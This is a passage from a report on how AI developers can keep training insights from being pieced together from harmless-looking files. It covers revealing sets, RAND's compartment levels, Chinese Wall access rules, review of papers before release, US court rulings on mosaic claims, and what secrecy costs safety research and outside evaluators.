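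The developer can also use the points to judge whether a secret is worth protecting. Restricting the invoice and the log takes 3 points and breaks three of the four sets. Breaking the fourth, which reveals that the developer combines the optimiser with the number format, takes another 5 points. If rivals already assume this, the developer could reasonably leave that set unbroken and avoid some over-classification.

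### One key piece or several

If a rule withholds only one member of each set and that piece leaks, readers can complete the set. A leaked piece that belongs to several sets exposes all of them, and a minimum hitting set tends to include such pieces.

Suppose each raised asset has a 10 per cent chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, and a rival already has everything in the lowest tier. If the developer has raised only the posting and the invoice, a leak of either one completes two sets. The chance that at least one leaks in a year is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

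The developer could instead withhold at least two members of every set, so that no single leak completes a set. In the formula, each sum would have to be at least 2 instead of 1. This requires withholding at least six assets, such as A, C, D, E, G and I.

The last column of the table gives the chance that both members of a revealing pair the developer has overlooked are still in the lowest tier. This assumes that there is one such pair among the twelve assets, equally likely to be any of the 65 pairs other than A and D.

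| Assets raised | Chance that leaks complete a known set within a year | Chance that an overlooked pair is fully exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (A, E) | 19% | 69% |
| 6 (A, C, D, E, G, I) | 4% | 23% |
| 9 (A to I) | 1% | 5% |

These figures are the best argument for raising more than the minimum. Raising all nine assets reduces the risk from overlooked pairs mainly because it leaves only three assets to combine. The six-asset choice provides much of that protection and still lets the developer publish the optimiser paper, the experts posting and the blog post.

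However, the calculation holds only if the leaks are independent. If one employee's account opens everything in the higher tier, a thief who steals that account gets all the raised assets at once, whether there are two or nine. Raising extra assets helps only if the developer also keeps them apart, for example in separate compartments, each open only to named people.

### Finding the revealing sets

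All of these calculations start from a list of revealing sets, which a real developer would have to compile. Checking every combination is feasible for twelve assets but not for a large company's documents. A company with 10,000 documents has about 167 billion groups of three, and checking them at the earlier price of one cent each would cost about $1.7 billion. Searching for similar documents would reduce the cost but could miss documents that complement each other without being similar.

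It is more practical to start from the secrets. The developer would choose a few facts to protect, such as the use of a number format in an unreleased model, and identify which assets could help reveal each one. That might leave a few dozen assets to search per secret. Thirty assets form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, few enough for an AI tool to check and for engineers to review the combinations most likely to reveal the secret.

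If only engineers who already know a secret judge which sets of assets reveal it, they will probably list too many. A layer name may seem to give everything away to the person who chose it but mean nothing to a rival. A better test would be to give the candidate assets to a capable colleague or AI model that doesn't know the secret and see what they infer. Failure to infer the secret would be weaker evidence than success, since a rival may know something the tester doesn't.

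The finished list would show a thief which files to steal and what they mean together, so it should be in at least the tier of the most important secret it mentions. RAND's treatment of code names suggests a way to limit access. Most employees would need to see only each file's tier, while a few authorised people could see the list that explains it.

A file's tier can itself reveal information. A restricted label on an ordinary invoice suggests that the invoice matters, especially if similar invoices have no label. A developer can make important files harder to spot by giving the same tier to a whole category, such as all data vendors' invoices, but this means restricting some harmless files.

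### Outside knowledge and substitutes

The list can also change without any action by the developer. Suppose a chip supplier announces that its new processors work best with the number format named in the job posting (A). A rival may now guess the format without seeing the posting. The set that contained the posting and the log shrinks to the log alone, and the posting also drops out of the set with the paper and the configuration fragment. If the developer had withheld the posting and the invoice, both of these sets would now be exposed.

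Withholding the configuration fragment, the log and the invoice (C, D and E) would still work. The announcement could replace the posting because the format was general knowledge about the industry, whereas the log describes the developer's own failed job. Withholding a piece that outsiders cannot supply is therefore safer, even if another piece appears in more sets.

Substitutes within the company cause a similar problem. An engineer's conference talk might name the same number format as the job posting. The developer then has to add two more revealing sets to its list, each with the talk in place of the posting, and would have to withhold the talk as well as the posting and the invoice. With three such substitutes, the developer would have to withhold five assets, but withholding just the configuration fragment, the log and the invoice instead would still be enough.

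Those three could have substitutes as well. The configuration settings, for example, might also appear in a design document or in a chat message about a failed run. A developer that lists each fact once, along with every file that contains it, is less likely to restrict one copy and forget the others. Restricting every copy can be much more burdensome than restricting the first file alone, and this may change which piece is least burdensome to withhold.

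### Reviewing labels as secrets age

Insights stay valuable for only a limited time, so a tier that made sense during a training run may be pointless after the model's release. But the developer cannot automatically lower the tier of every asset connected with an old secret, because some of those assets may also belong to sets that are restricted to protect newer secrets.

Suppose the developer has withheld the configuration fragment, the log and the invoice (C, D and E). It then releases the model with a technical report that names the optimiser and the number format but not the parts of the model that use the format. The facts protected by the first two sets are now public, so those sets no longer matter. The invoice must stay withheld because withholding it still protects the chemistry project and the amount of data the developer discards.

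The configuration fragment, the log and the job posting together show which parts of the model use the format. The developer did not need a separate entry for this combination while it was withholding the fragment and the log to protect other facts. Those reasons no longer apply, and now that the format is public, the fragment and the log are enough to reveal where it is used. The developer can lower the tier of one but not both. Based on the earlier estimates of how much each restriction hinders work, it should release the fragment, which engineers use every day, and keep the layer names out of the log.

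A developer therefore has to recheck its list whenever it publishes something, a secret expires or outsiders learn a relevant fact. It can later lower the tier of a file it has restricted for too long, but raising the tier of a file it released too soon will not recover the copies outsiders already have.

Thiergart and colleagues require a review of each staff position's sensitivity level every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly. The same schedule would suit files restricted to protect long-lived secrets. But if an insight will be valuable for only a few months, an annual review could leave the files restricted long after the reason had gone. The developer could give each revealing set an expiry date when adding it to the list, although it would have to guess how soon rivals will catch up.

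## Compartments, monitoring and review before release

A tier protects a file the same way regardless of what else its reader has seen. A developer that also controls who can combine files can leave more of them in the lowest tier. To control this, it can divide research among groups that cannot read one another's files, watch for people who collect material from several groups, and check each publication against earlier ones.

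### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartments, each open only to named people, as the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. Each of RAND's five insight security levels corresponds to a class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | How the company separates its research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000 | No separation |
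| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Documented compartments, access lists and monitored transfers |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Separate encryption keys and few or no shared systems |
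| 5 | 1,000 experts with years, up to $1 billion and state support | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers |

RAND based the levels on expert judgement. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten by submitting worksheets, and RAND interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each class of attacker and which defences would work. RAND then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. No company tested the finished levels against real attackers. RAND lists only one participant as an expert in AI research, so the group probably knew more about preventing theft than about how restrictions affect researchers.

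The study identifies 44 ways to steal an insight. It takes 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and adds six, such as drawing out secrets in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The list does not include combining individually harmless material. The compartments therefore address that risk only indirectly, by limiting how much any one person or intruder can reach.

### One request at every level

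Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels differ by following one request through a hypothetical company. Its training team has developed a recipe that needs much less computing than competitors' do. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix to decide which data to prioritise.

If the company has no security programme for its insights, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who takes over the laptop or any of those accounts gets the recipe, and the company cannot tell how many copies exist. At level 1, the company has secure logins and encrypted, logged messages, but Chen, like any other employee, can still open the training team's repository and read the full recipe.

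At level 2, Chen can no longer open the repository. Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends only a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, because that is all Chen needs. The arrangement depends on managers' judgement, but an attacker who takes over Chen's account now gets only her own team's files and whatever others have sent her.

Level 3 turns this habit into a procedure. The training team's compartment is code-named ALPINE and Chen's is SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner approves the request, and a researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

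At level 4, two authorised people must approve the transfer. Chen's copy has a unique marker, so the company can trace a leak to her. Software tags any document she bases on that copy and restricts where she can send the document. The compartments use different encryption keys, so an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's own files.

At level 5, Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive. Two people must be present for the handover.

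Chen receives much the same information at level 2 and above. The higher levels make the rest of the recipe harder to steal and probably make her wait longer.

Even the single summary in the example could help a rival more than it appears to. Like the optimiser paper in the earlier example, it might show that a rival can test one design choice, here the data filter, separately from the others. Later summaries might show the same for other choices. The alert in the example would not flag them, because only the first transfer between two compartments counts as new. The person who writes each summary would have to read the earlier ones to see what they reveal together.

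### Watching for accumulation

At level 3, the company logs whenever someone reads, writes or exports material across a compartment boundary, and analyses the logs together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that repeated copying from several compartments into one place must trigger an alert and a review. Other software learns each person's usual behaviour and flags large changes, such as a sudden rise in the number of files they open.

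Suppose a company with 1,000 employees sets an alert for anyone who copies from three or more compartments into one folder within a week. If 1 per cent of employees do this each week for good reasons, such as preparing a product launch, the company gets about 520 false alerts a year. If each alert takes an hour to review, the reviews take roughly a third of one person's working time, which is manageable. But a thief who copies from one compartment a month never triggers the alert. Extending the period to a year would catch the thief, but it would also flag many senior researchers.

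The alerts also depend on where the compartments are. A company creates compartments for research it already considers sensitive, so a data vendor's invoice and a list of evaluation names may both be outside them. Someone could copy both files into one folder without crossing a compartment boundary.

RAND's other measure against accumulation is to assemble sensitive components only while a job needs them. For example, one team might keep the optimiser settings, another the number formats and a third the list of training data. The build system would combine them only for a training run, so an intruder who entered one team's repository between runs would find only that team's part.

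The protection is weaker during a run, which may last for weeks. The computer may also write the combined recipe to disk when it runs short of memory or hibernates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend encrypting the disk space that serves as extra memory and turning hibernation off. The build system's account is another weak point because it can read all three parts. At level 3, administrators get access to such systems only for a stated task, and that access expires automatically.

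### Letting past access limit future access

Financial firms have long had to keep certain combinations of information away from individual employees. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a mathematical model. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise a competing oil company, but may advise a bank. The model groups the files on each client into a dataset, and the datasets of competing clients into a conflict class. An analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a dataset the analyst has already used, or to a conflict class in which the analyst has not yet opened any files.

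Suppose the firm has files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst can open any of them. After opening Oil Company A's file, the analyst can still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. A colleague who starts with Oil Company B can't open Oil Company A's file. None of the files has changed tier. The computer checks each request against a record of who has opened which files.

*Lattices for Security Policies* (Foley, 1990) gives a smaller example, in which an operator of a missile database may see a missile's longitude or latitude but not both. The payroll lists needed this kind of rule.

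For an AI developer, revealing sets could take the place of competing clients. Let P be everything that is public, and H the files an employee has already opened. The system would let the employee open a new file x only if

no revealing set lies entirely within H ∪ P ∪ {x}

where ∪ means "combined with".

Suppose the developer in the worked example has published its two job postings, its optimiser paper and its blog post (A, F, B and H). It has restricted the configuration fragment and the error log (C and D), either of which would now complete a set with the published material. The remaining danger is that someone who has the data invoice (E) also opens the evaluation list (G) or the storage ticket (I). An analyst who has opened the evaluation list is therefore allowed to open the storage ticket but not the invoice, and one who starts with the invoice is allowed to open neither. The developer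 has raised two files to a higher tier, whereas the least burdensome choice of tiers raised three. The difference is small here but could be larger in a company with many files that are dangerous only in pairs.

Brewer and Nash's own rule would be stricter. If all three files were in one conflict class, an analyst could open only one of them, even though the evaluation list and the storage ticket reveal nothing when combined.

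*enclawed* (2026), a design for securing AI assistants, describes the Brewer–Nash model as specific to finance and independent of tiers, but easy to add through compartments. The model restricts access according to what a person has already read, which a clearance level doesn't record. Brewer and Nash illustrate the difference with an employee who falls ill. Suppose the accountant who handles the data invoices is ill, and a manager wants a tester to cover. The tester's clearance is high enough, but only the record of past access shows that the tester has already read the evaluation list.

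Such a wall can also leave work undone. A firm needs at least as many analysts as there are datasets in its largest conflict class, and may need more if analysts choose freely which datasets to open. If a firm has five analysts and all of them have opened Oil Company A's files, nobody can serve Oil Company B. An AI developer would have a similar problem as its researchers opened more files over the years and the system refused more of their requests. The developer could reduce this by deleting revealing sets from the list once their secrets no longer need protection, and by exempting people who already know the secret.

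The model's second rule is meant to prevent indirect leaks. One analyst might copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read them. The rule stops people from writing to one client's files while they can read another client's undisguised information. Applied strictly in a research company, it would prevent someone with access to two compartments from writing a report in either. Disguised information may circulate freely, like the summary Chen receives. Brewer and Nash assume that disguising works and set aside the problem of inference.

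Foley points out that a model of this kind covers only what passes through the system, and that a person can always retype a secret or pass it on by telephone. The access record also doesn't include what employees learned in meetings or in previous jobs.

AI agents make it more important to count access by person. Brewer and Nash insist on this because someone could otherwise open two conflicting datasets through different programs. If a company counted each agent's access separately, an employee could send one agent to read the invoices and another to read the evaluation list. An assistant that can read more than its user would also let the user get around the wall.

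*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) credits the Chinese Wall and related models with the idea that restrictions should travel with data, which stops an agent from removing a confidential document's restrictions by running it through a summarising tool. It adds that research on agents has not yet fully adopted a newer form of the idea, in which a file's restrictions depend on its history as well as its label. A summary based on the invoice and the evaluation list would then be treated as if it contained both files, even if it quoted neither.

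### Reviewing a release against earlier ones

Publishing an asset lets every reader combine it with what they have already seen. A reviewer therefore has to ask what a new paper or job posting would reveal to someone who has read everything already public. To answer that, the company needs a running record of disclosures. Motro and colleagues propose naming the specific secrets in a database. The record could be organised the same way, with an entry for each secret that shows what is already public and which pieces are still missing. The entries should include relevant statements by suppliers, former employees and other companies.

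The table shows how the record would work if the hypothetical developer published four of its assets in this order.

| Proposed release | What remains unpublished in the affected sets | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser paper (B) | Number-format posting and configuration fragment (A, C) | Publish |
| Number-format posting (A) | Configuration fragment alone (C); error log alone (D) | Restrict C and remove the layer names from D, then publish |
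| Posting for subject experts (F) | Invoice and evaluation list (E, G) | Publish, and keep E and G apart |
| Blog post on data filtering (H) | Invoice and storage ticket (E, I) | Publish, and keep E and I apart |

In this example, the reviewer approves all four releases, but three of the approvals require someone to change how the company handles its internal files. A recruiter who approved the number-format posting alone would have no reason to contact the engineers who keep the log.

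The order of release also matters. If the posting came out first, only the log would need immediate attention. The configuration fragment would become critical when the researchers submitted their paper, and they would then have to arrange a restriction, partly because of the posting. Reviewers who decide each case as it arrives may approve an unimportant blog post that makes it unsafe to publish a valuable paper later. They could avoid this by considering the releases planned for the next few months together.

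A release can also complete a set for people inside the company. An employee could safely read both the invoice and the evaluation list while the posting for subject experts was unpublished. Once the posting appears, that employee has all three pieces, and the company can't take back what they have read. Before approving the posting, the reviewer should check the access record for anyone who has read both documents and decide whether to trust them with the secret.

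The record covers only combinations the company has thought of. To look for others, the reviewer could give two AI models the public material related to a secret, and give one of them the draft as well. If only the model with the draft infers the secret, the draft has probably supplied the missing information. The reviewer should repeat the comparison several times because a model's guesses vary, and should use a system that does not pass the draft to outsiders.

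### When publication review should begin

By level 3, RAND's benchmark requires formal labels, code names and software that monitors for leaks, but it does not require publication review until level 4. From that level up, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive research, and tells staff what they can safely share.

The late start may make sense for a document that discloses a whole method. At level 3, such a document should already have a label that prevents its release. Employees at level 2 receive security training, so some will ask before they publish. Fully reviewing every publication would also slow down companies that mainly fear ordinary criminals.

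Waiting until level 4 to control combinations is probably too late. The fragments have no restrictive label, so the level 3 controls don't stop their release. RAND's levels are based on the attacker's budget, but an amateur can read a public website as easily as an intelligence agency can, and AI models can now help the amateur interpret it. A company that reaches level 4 after several years at lower levels can't withdraw what it published during those years.

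Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not describe comparing a draft with earlier releases, even at level 4. A reviewer could also decide that a job posting does not touch on sensitive research, since it looks harmless by itself.

A company could begin at level 2 with a short record covering its few most valuable secrets. Staff would check a release against the record only if it mentioned a related subject, so most postings and blog posts would need no further review. RAND's benchmarks allow this because they describe a rough minimum for each level rather than a compliance checklist.

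### What separation has cost AI developers

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the first two levels and on the need for compartments. They disagreed sharply about measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Both sides generally accepted that there was a threat and that strong security was expensive, but they differed over whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate that cost.

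Suppose each of a developer's researchers loses one working day a month, or about 5 per cent of their time, waiting for approvals and summaries. If research slowed by the same amount, a year's progress would take about 12.6 months. A developer that cared only about its lead would then benefit from the restrictions only if they delayed its rivals by more than about three weeks a year.

This calculation leaves out the discoveries that are lost when staff can't combine material. A researcher may solve a problem by connecting one team's failed experiment with another team's data, and restrictions meant to keep thieves from making such connections also stop the company's own staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise this difficulty at level 5, where staff in the most sensitive compartments are allowed to work in only one, although AI researchers often need to combine insights from several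 fields.

OpenAI's "tenting" system is the best-known example of compartments in practice. SiliconANGLE (July 2025) reported that it limits information to employees admitted to a project. The system separated code, data and conversations, and OpenAI used it for the o1 reasoning model. Staff could discuss o1 only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OODA Loop reported in *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* that the company had been tightening security since 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

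City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no figures. These articles appear to draw on the same Financial Times report, so they do not confirm one another.

The benefit is just as hard to measure. Tenting may have helped keep o1's method secret before the launch, but DeepSeek's paper showed that it could not protect the general idea for long afterwards.

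Google DeepMind has tightened its control over publications. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, according to an extract on Slashdot, that the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also need several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocks some papers entirely, including those with sensitive details of its Gemini models.

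An embargo works well for a secret that will soon lose its value, because competitors may have found the method themselves by the time the paper appears. It is less effective at preventing readers from combining the paper with other material. A paper held for six months can still supply the missing piece about the next model, and there may be more public fragments to combine it with by then. None of the accounts mentions a check against earlier releases.

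One current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports an outside executive's warning that the restrictions will hold back the whole field, but this is a prediction.

Companies can also use review for purposes other than protecting methods. According to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. A review for combinations would be especially open to such misuse, because a reviewer can reject a harmless paper by citing other material that its authors may not be allowed to see. The company could require the reviewer to record which secret the paper would help reveal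 and which other material would contribute, and let a second person with access to the record hear appeals.

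## Limits on mosaic claims: court experience and the cost of secrecy

A reviewer who rejects a harmless-looking paper because of other material its authors aren't allowed to see is asking them to trust that the danger is real. US agencies have asked judges for the same trust since at least 1972. Judges have usually given it, often without much evidence, so agencies have been able to use the mosaic argument, though sound in itself, to withhold almost anything.

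### A former CIA officer's book

Victor Marchetti, who left the CIA in 1969 after almost 14 years, had signed an agreement not to reveal classified information. In 1972 he offered magazines an article about his work there, and the government sued to stop him. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit required him to submit his writing to the CIA before publication. The agency had to answer within 30 days and could block only classified information that was not already public.

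Marchetti could ask a court to review a refusal, but the judges would check only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, not whether the CIA had been right to classify it. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that the importance of one item often depends on many others, so what seems "trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broad view. It thought judges could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to have that view.

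One of the three judges, Craven, agreed with the result but not with a rule that courts could never review a classification. Craven would have let a challenger try to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a classification was arbitrary. Marchetti would still have found that hard to prove because he could not see the other pieces of the mosaic.

Marchetti then wrote a book with John Marks, a former State Department employee. The Fourth Circuit's *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* records that the CIA demanded 339 deletions. The agency later dropped about half of them, and the publisher printed the book in 1974 with 168 gaps. According to MTSU's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the book was the first publication that the US government censored in advance. The CIA's retreat suggests many of its original demands were weak, or at least not worth defending.

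### Surveillance, unit ratings and research grants

In the 1970s, opponents of the Vietnam War sued over surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA had searched international messages for names on watchlists in a programme called MINARET, and had obtained telegrams from cable companies in another called SHAMROCK. The government refused to say whether it had intercepted any particular plaintiff's messages, because the answer could help a foreign analyst work out which channels the NSA was monitoring. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of harmless-looking pieces.

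The trial judge had considered secret evidence that the plaintiffs' lawyers could not see. The judge accepted the government's claim for MINARET but not for SHAMROCK, which congressional investigators had already exposed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the claim for both. It also ruled that the plaintiffs could not continue their case merely by showing that their names were on a watchlist.

Most later disputes arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from US agencies. One of its nine exemptions covers properly classified records. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), the Army withheld ratings of major combat units because together they could reveal the country's overall military capability. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982), a trial judge ordered their release, but the appeals court reversed. It found that the Army's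 sworn statements specifically described the information and the damage from release, and held that such statements deserve "the utmost deference".

The requester in *Taylor* also argued that people could get around the compilation problem. The judges disagreed, partly because the Army assured them that it would quickly detect any attempt. The Army could give that assurance because it held every rating and saw every request, but an AI developer cannot do the same for its job postings, which anyone can save without being noticed.

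The Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned MKULTRA, a CIA project that funded research into brainwashing and interrogation between 1953 and 1966. Two requesters wanted the grant proposals, the contracts and the names of the institutions and researchers. The Court noted that the CIA had released all the proposals and contracts. According to an earlier appeal in the same dispute, *Sims v. Central Intelligence Agency*, 59 of the 80 institutions had agreed to let the CIA identify them. The agency withheld the names of the other 21 and of all 185 researchers.

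The CIA said it could not recruit sources if it exposed them. The Department of Justice argued that naming an institution could reveal who had done the research there, and the Supreme Court left that judgement to the CIA's director. The inference is plausible, since a reader could compare a released proposal with the published work of an institution's staff. But readers could draw the same inference about the 59 institutions the CIA had already named, and the court did not require the agency to show that researchers at the other 21 were easier to identify.

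In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), another appeals court applied the mosaic idea to research. A Quaker organisation had requested the department's bulletins of technical abstracts. The court accepted that information harmless by itself might be harmful in context. The bulletins resembled the lists of project titles that Quist discussed, and Quist would have protected some individual entries rather than the whole bulletins.

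The Supreme Court repeated the remark about trivial information in *Sims*. The D.C. Circuit quoted it in 2010 in *United States v. Maynard*, where this time it helped a suspect. The police had tracked a car for a month without a valid warrant, and the judges held that a month of movements reveals far more than any single journey. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* reproduces the passage containing the quotation.

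### Cases in which judges wanted more

The Navy withheld records of the total quantities of prescription drugs it supplied to Congress's physician, although they named no patients. The Department of Justice reported that a trial judge agreed in April 1982 that one drug "could be the missing link" for someone who already knew a little about a politician's health. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reasoning in 1983 because a mere possibility of identifying a patient was not enough to justify withholding the records. The Navy's argument was similar in form to the CIA's in *Sims*, but it concerned medical privacy, which judges felt more able to assess than intelligence.

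A later dispute concerned the FBI's "search slips", which list the files it finds when it handles a FOIA request. The law sometimes lets the FBI answer that it has no records when it does have some, for example to protect an informant. In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the FBI argued that a skilled requester could use the slips to spot these rare cases.

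This claim was unusually precise because it identified the secret, how it could be inferred and who might infer it. There was also an argument for withholding every slip, since refusing only in sensitive cases would reveal which cases those were. According to Lawfare, Judge Randolph Moss nevertheless allowed the FBI to withhold slips only case by case, when release could complete a mosaic.

### An article from public sources

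In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. Morland said the article came from public sources and interviews. The government replied that parts of it were not public and that publication would help other countries build the weapon. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons can be secret even if a private citizen works it out.

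Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would restrict freedom of the press, while a mistaken release might contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November.

The order delayed one article by about half a year but could not stop someone else from studying the same sources. Readers could probably also infer from it which article to take seriously. Warren's concern about the size of the harm was reasonable, but it did not show that a ban could prevent that harm.

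### Why the argument is hard to refute

David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, examined these claims in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). According to the summary on Free Government Information, Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but finds that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can disprove and that invite abuse. They used it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer similarly writes in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact but controversial as a justification for withholding information or silencing people.

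A requester can normally challenge secrecy by showing that a document is harmless, but this does not work against a mosaic claim, because under the theory the dangerous pieces are expected to look harmless. The requester also cannot show that the document would remain harmless when combined with other material, because the agency need not identify that material and the requester may not know it exists.

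Saying that a file could complete a mosaic can be an empty claim, because it is true of every file. In secret sharing, any file, such as a canteen menu, can serve as one share of any secret of the same length. Someone who knows the secret only has to write a second share to match the menu, digit by digit, as the developer in the earlier example did for its coin toss.

A mosaic claim depends on whether a suitable partner exists and whether an adversary could get it. Nobody could write the menu's partner without already knowing the secret, except by extraordinary luck. The job posting and the error log in the worked example, however, are real files that both mention the same number format. A claim can therefore be tested once the person making it identifies the other pieces.

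### The case for deference

Judges have good reasons to trust agencies. An agency knows what its adversaries already have, which a judge usually does not. Explaining why one piece matters may require the agency to reveal the others. Officials also cannot take back a document after releasing it, whereas a requester can ask again later for one that was wrongly withheld.

The last reason is weaker than it looks, because information for a public debate may be useless once the debate is over. It also ignores probability. Suppose a released document has a one in 10,000 chance of completing a mosaic, which would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 units, so a benefit of 1 unit would justify release. A judge who defers whenever harm is possible never makes this comparison.

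Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, studied how judges treat classified records under FOIA. The law puts the burden of proof on the government and requires judges to review its claims afresh, but judges generally accept an agency's statement if it is logical and plausible. In Perlin's sample, they upheld the government's claims 76.2 per cent of the time when its submissions were substandard, and the quality of the submissions had no statistically significant effect on the result. Some of the records may still have deserved protection, but agencies had little reason to justify their claims well.

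Closer checking can expose plain mistakes. In 1981, *The Washington Post* requested records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. Seven years into the case, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample, and the Defense Department agreed to reconsider some of it. Perlin reports that one document it then released was the text of an Associated Press news report. The department had not mentioned this in its submissions to the court.

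Perlin proposes that agencies state the probability that disclosure would cause damage. An official could invent a number, but judges could at least compare it with the numbers in other cases and ask what it was based on.

Most of the reasons courts defer to mosaic claims do not apply inside an AI company. A senior engineer can see the other pieces, understands the field and can explain the danger to a colleague with the right access. A regulator or outside evaluator is more like a judge, and depends on the company to describe what it has withheld.

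### What secrecy costs an AI developer

Dividing research into compartments slows it down. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) warns that strict security could also make it harder to hire talented people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. The article is commentary and gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound, since a researcher who can't publish has less to show the next employer. Researchers who leave for this reason also take unwritten knowledge to competitors.

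Safety research is especially exposed to mosaic claims. To repeat an experiment on how training made a model deceptive, other researchers need to know how the developer trained it. A reviewer can easily argue that those details would help a rival reconstruct the training recipe. Suppose a company reviews 200 safety papers a year, and two of them would reveal a training method when combined with other material. If the reviewer catches both but also blocks 5 per cent of the rest, the company withholds about ten harmless papers to stop two harmful ones. This may be worth it if the two secrets are valuable, but somebody should weigh their value against that of the withheld research.

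Outside evaluators have less to examine when a developer restricts access. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on behalf of RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from Google. They describe three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator can question a model but receives only basic documentation. At the middle level, the evaluator may also see the model's output token probabilities and more detail about its training. The highest level includes the weights and training data.

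More access allows better tests, because an evaluator who can only question a model may misjudge why it behaves as it does. But Hurel and colleagues list the risk of "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about a developer's process to build a similar model. They associate this risk even with access to a model's outputs, and add that seemingly low-risk access can help an attacker do something more serious.

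This is a mosaic claim, and a developer could use it to refuse almost any request. But Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and they recommend protections suited to each evaluation instead of blanket restrictions. For example, a developer could give an evaluator the training details for one test, for a limited time, on a system that blocks copying. This would protect the recipe better than sending the documents, and it would give the evaluator much more information than a refusal.

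Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from noticing a danger. AI Frontiers points out that policymakers and auditors cannot see the risks of models that companies use only internally. It argues for both stronger security and more disclosure to government. The two are compatible if the government protects what it receives.

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally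 within 15 days.

None of these documents has to contain a training recipe. Developers may also remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could stretch the exception by arguing that even the description would complete a mosaic, but an investigator could later use the full text to check whether the developer was being honest.

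The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to give regulators technical documentation on request. The documentation covers the training process in more detail than anything the public sees, and the law requires officials who receive it to keep it confidential.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office detailed safety reports on the models with the greatest risks. They publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce those risks, but may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. As Hurel and colleagues explain, signatories also promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components where appropriate.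 The code does not define appropriate access, so a developer could refuse it with a vague mosaic claim.

Both systems keep most technical detail out of public documents, so a developer can seldom justify withholding a whole report on the grounds that rivals might combine it with other material. The regulator's own files pose a greater risk, because the AI Office could hold documentation from several competitors and a thief could compare their methods. The office would have to protect that collection more carefully than any one company's documents.

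### Tests for a mosaic claim

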